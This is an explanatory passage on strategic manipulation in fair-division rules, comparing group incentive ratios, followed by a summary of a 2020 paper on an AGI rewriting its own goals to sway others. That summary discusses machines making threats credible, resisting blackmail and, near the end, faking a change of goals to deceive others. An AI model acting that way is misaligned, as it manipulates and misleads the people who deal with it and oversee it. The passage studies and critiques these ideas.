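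With more detailed valuations, maximum Nash welfare loses this protection. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measure how much a group can gain in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*. Their group incentive ratio is the largest factor by which every member of a group can multiply the value of its own share at once. The strong version is the largest factor by which any one member can do so without another member losing. For a single agent, both equal the ordinary incentive ratio.

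Huang and colleagues compare three rules for groups of up to c agents. Under probabilistic serial, every agent consumes its favourite remaining good at the same speed until nothing is left. Under round-robin, agents take turns picking indivisible goods.

| Rule | Most that every member can gain at once | Most that one member can gain if no other loses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare | 2 times | c + 1 times |
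| Probabilistic serial | c + 1 times | c + 1 times |
| Round-robin | c + 1 times | No limit when c is 2 or more |

All three rules limit a lone agent to doubling its share, but they differ widely once agents cooperate. Under maximum Nash welfare, three agents that change their values together can't all more than double their shares, though one might get up to four times its share without hurting the other two. The group would then need a way to reward the members who gained nothing. Group strategyproofness corresponds to a strong ratio of 1 for groups of every size.

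### Responses outside the division

Rivals can also respond in ways that no division rule controls. Someone who comes to want what a colleague wants may get the same share as before but lose the colleague's help with other work. Rivals may also reward a change. Under partial allocation, the second agent in the two-region example would pay the first to want only B, because that would double the second's share and leave the first no worse off.

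Rivals may press for a different rule, too. In the two-region example, suppose the agents eat the cake from opposite ends and the second agent decides who starts where. It makes the first agent start on the right, so the second gets all of A and the first gets only B. If the first agent comes to want only A, the second gets half of A from either end, so it has no reason to object if the first asks to start on the left. Starting there gives the first agent 0.75 by its original values. The change is risky, because the first agent would get only 0.25 if it still had to start on the right. The rule is strategyproof under either arrangement, but the second agent's choice between them depends on what the first agent wants.

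A seller can respond in the same way, as with the painting sold under a price cap. A second-price auction is strategyproof if the seller sets the minimum price in advance, but a seller who first learns how much a bidder values the item will set a lower minimum if that value has fallen.

### Artificial agents that rewrite their goals

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that a machine with general intelligence might change its own goals to influence others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues object that a more intelligent machine would see more clearly which goals bring it better treatment, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence, unless it was powerful enough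 to ignore everyone else.

They set three conditions for such a change. The machine must expect to do better by its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. They also say the machine would change its goals only to alter how others behave, so their argument depends on others responding to the change.

Most of their cases work like cut-and-choose, where a rival's best move depends on what it expects the agent to do later. A machine promises to reward Alice if she treats it well, but once she has, it has no reason to reward her. If it visibly comes to hate breaking its word, she can believe the promise. The same change makes its threats credible, and there is little point in blackmailing a machine that hates giving in to blackmail. In another case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would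 find any share below $80 unbearable can expect to get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. Under a rule that gives each agent $50 whatever they report, an agent would gain nothing by changing its values in this way.

Machines can also gain from changing their values in ways that a strategyproof rule does not prevent. In one case, a machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks jointly change to value the two equally, to create trust. The benefit comes from their later cooperation. In another case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it visibly comes to hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. The machine gains from their retaliation, which is not part of any division.

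Miller and colleagues also show how a series of value changes can go wrong. After the paperclip and thumbtack machines have formed their alliance, a stronger machine threatens war unless both come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. The allies judge the offer by their new values and accept, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. By its original values, the paperclip machine has brought about the worst possible result, although each change looked like an improvement when it was made. To prevent this, the machine could make itself refuse, from its first change onward, any later change that is worse by its original values. But its allies would then have less reason to trust its new values.

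A machine would do even better if it could convince others that its goals had changed when they hadn't, since actually changing them would sometimes lead it to act against its old goals. Miller and colleagues expect others to know this and to demand evidence that is hard to fake, such as access to the machine's code.

Miller and colleagues argue from stories and simple games, and don't estimate how large or how common the gains would be. The theorem of Heifetz and colleagues supports their general claim, because it shows that some small visible change in values is nearly always beneficial in smooth games. It gives less support to their most extreme prediction, that fierce competition would make machines give up almost all of their original goals. In the quantity game, each owner stops at a bonus of 1/5, because a larger one would lose more through overproduction than it gained from the rival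 producing less. Miller and colleagues reach their prediction by assuming that giving more weight to influencing others always brings a machine more resources, and that any machine with slightly fewer resources than its competitors dies.
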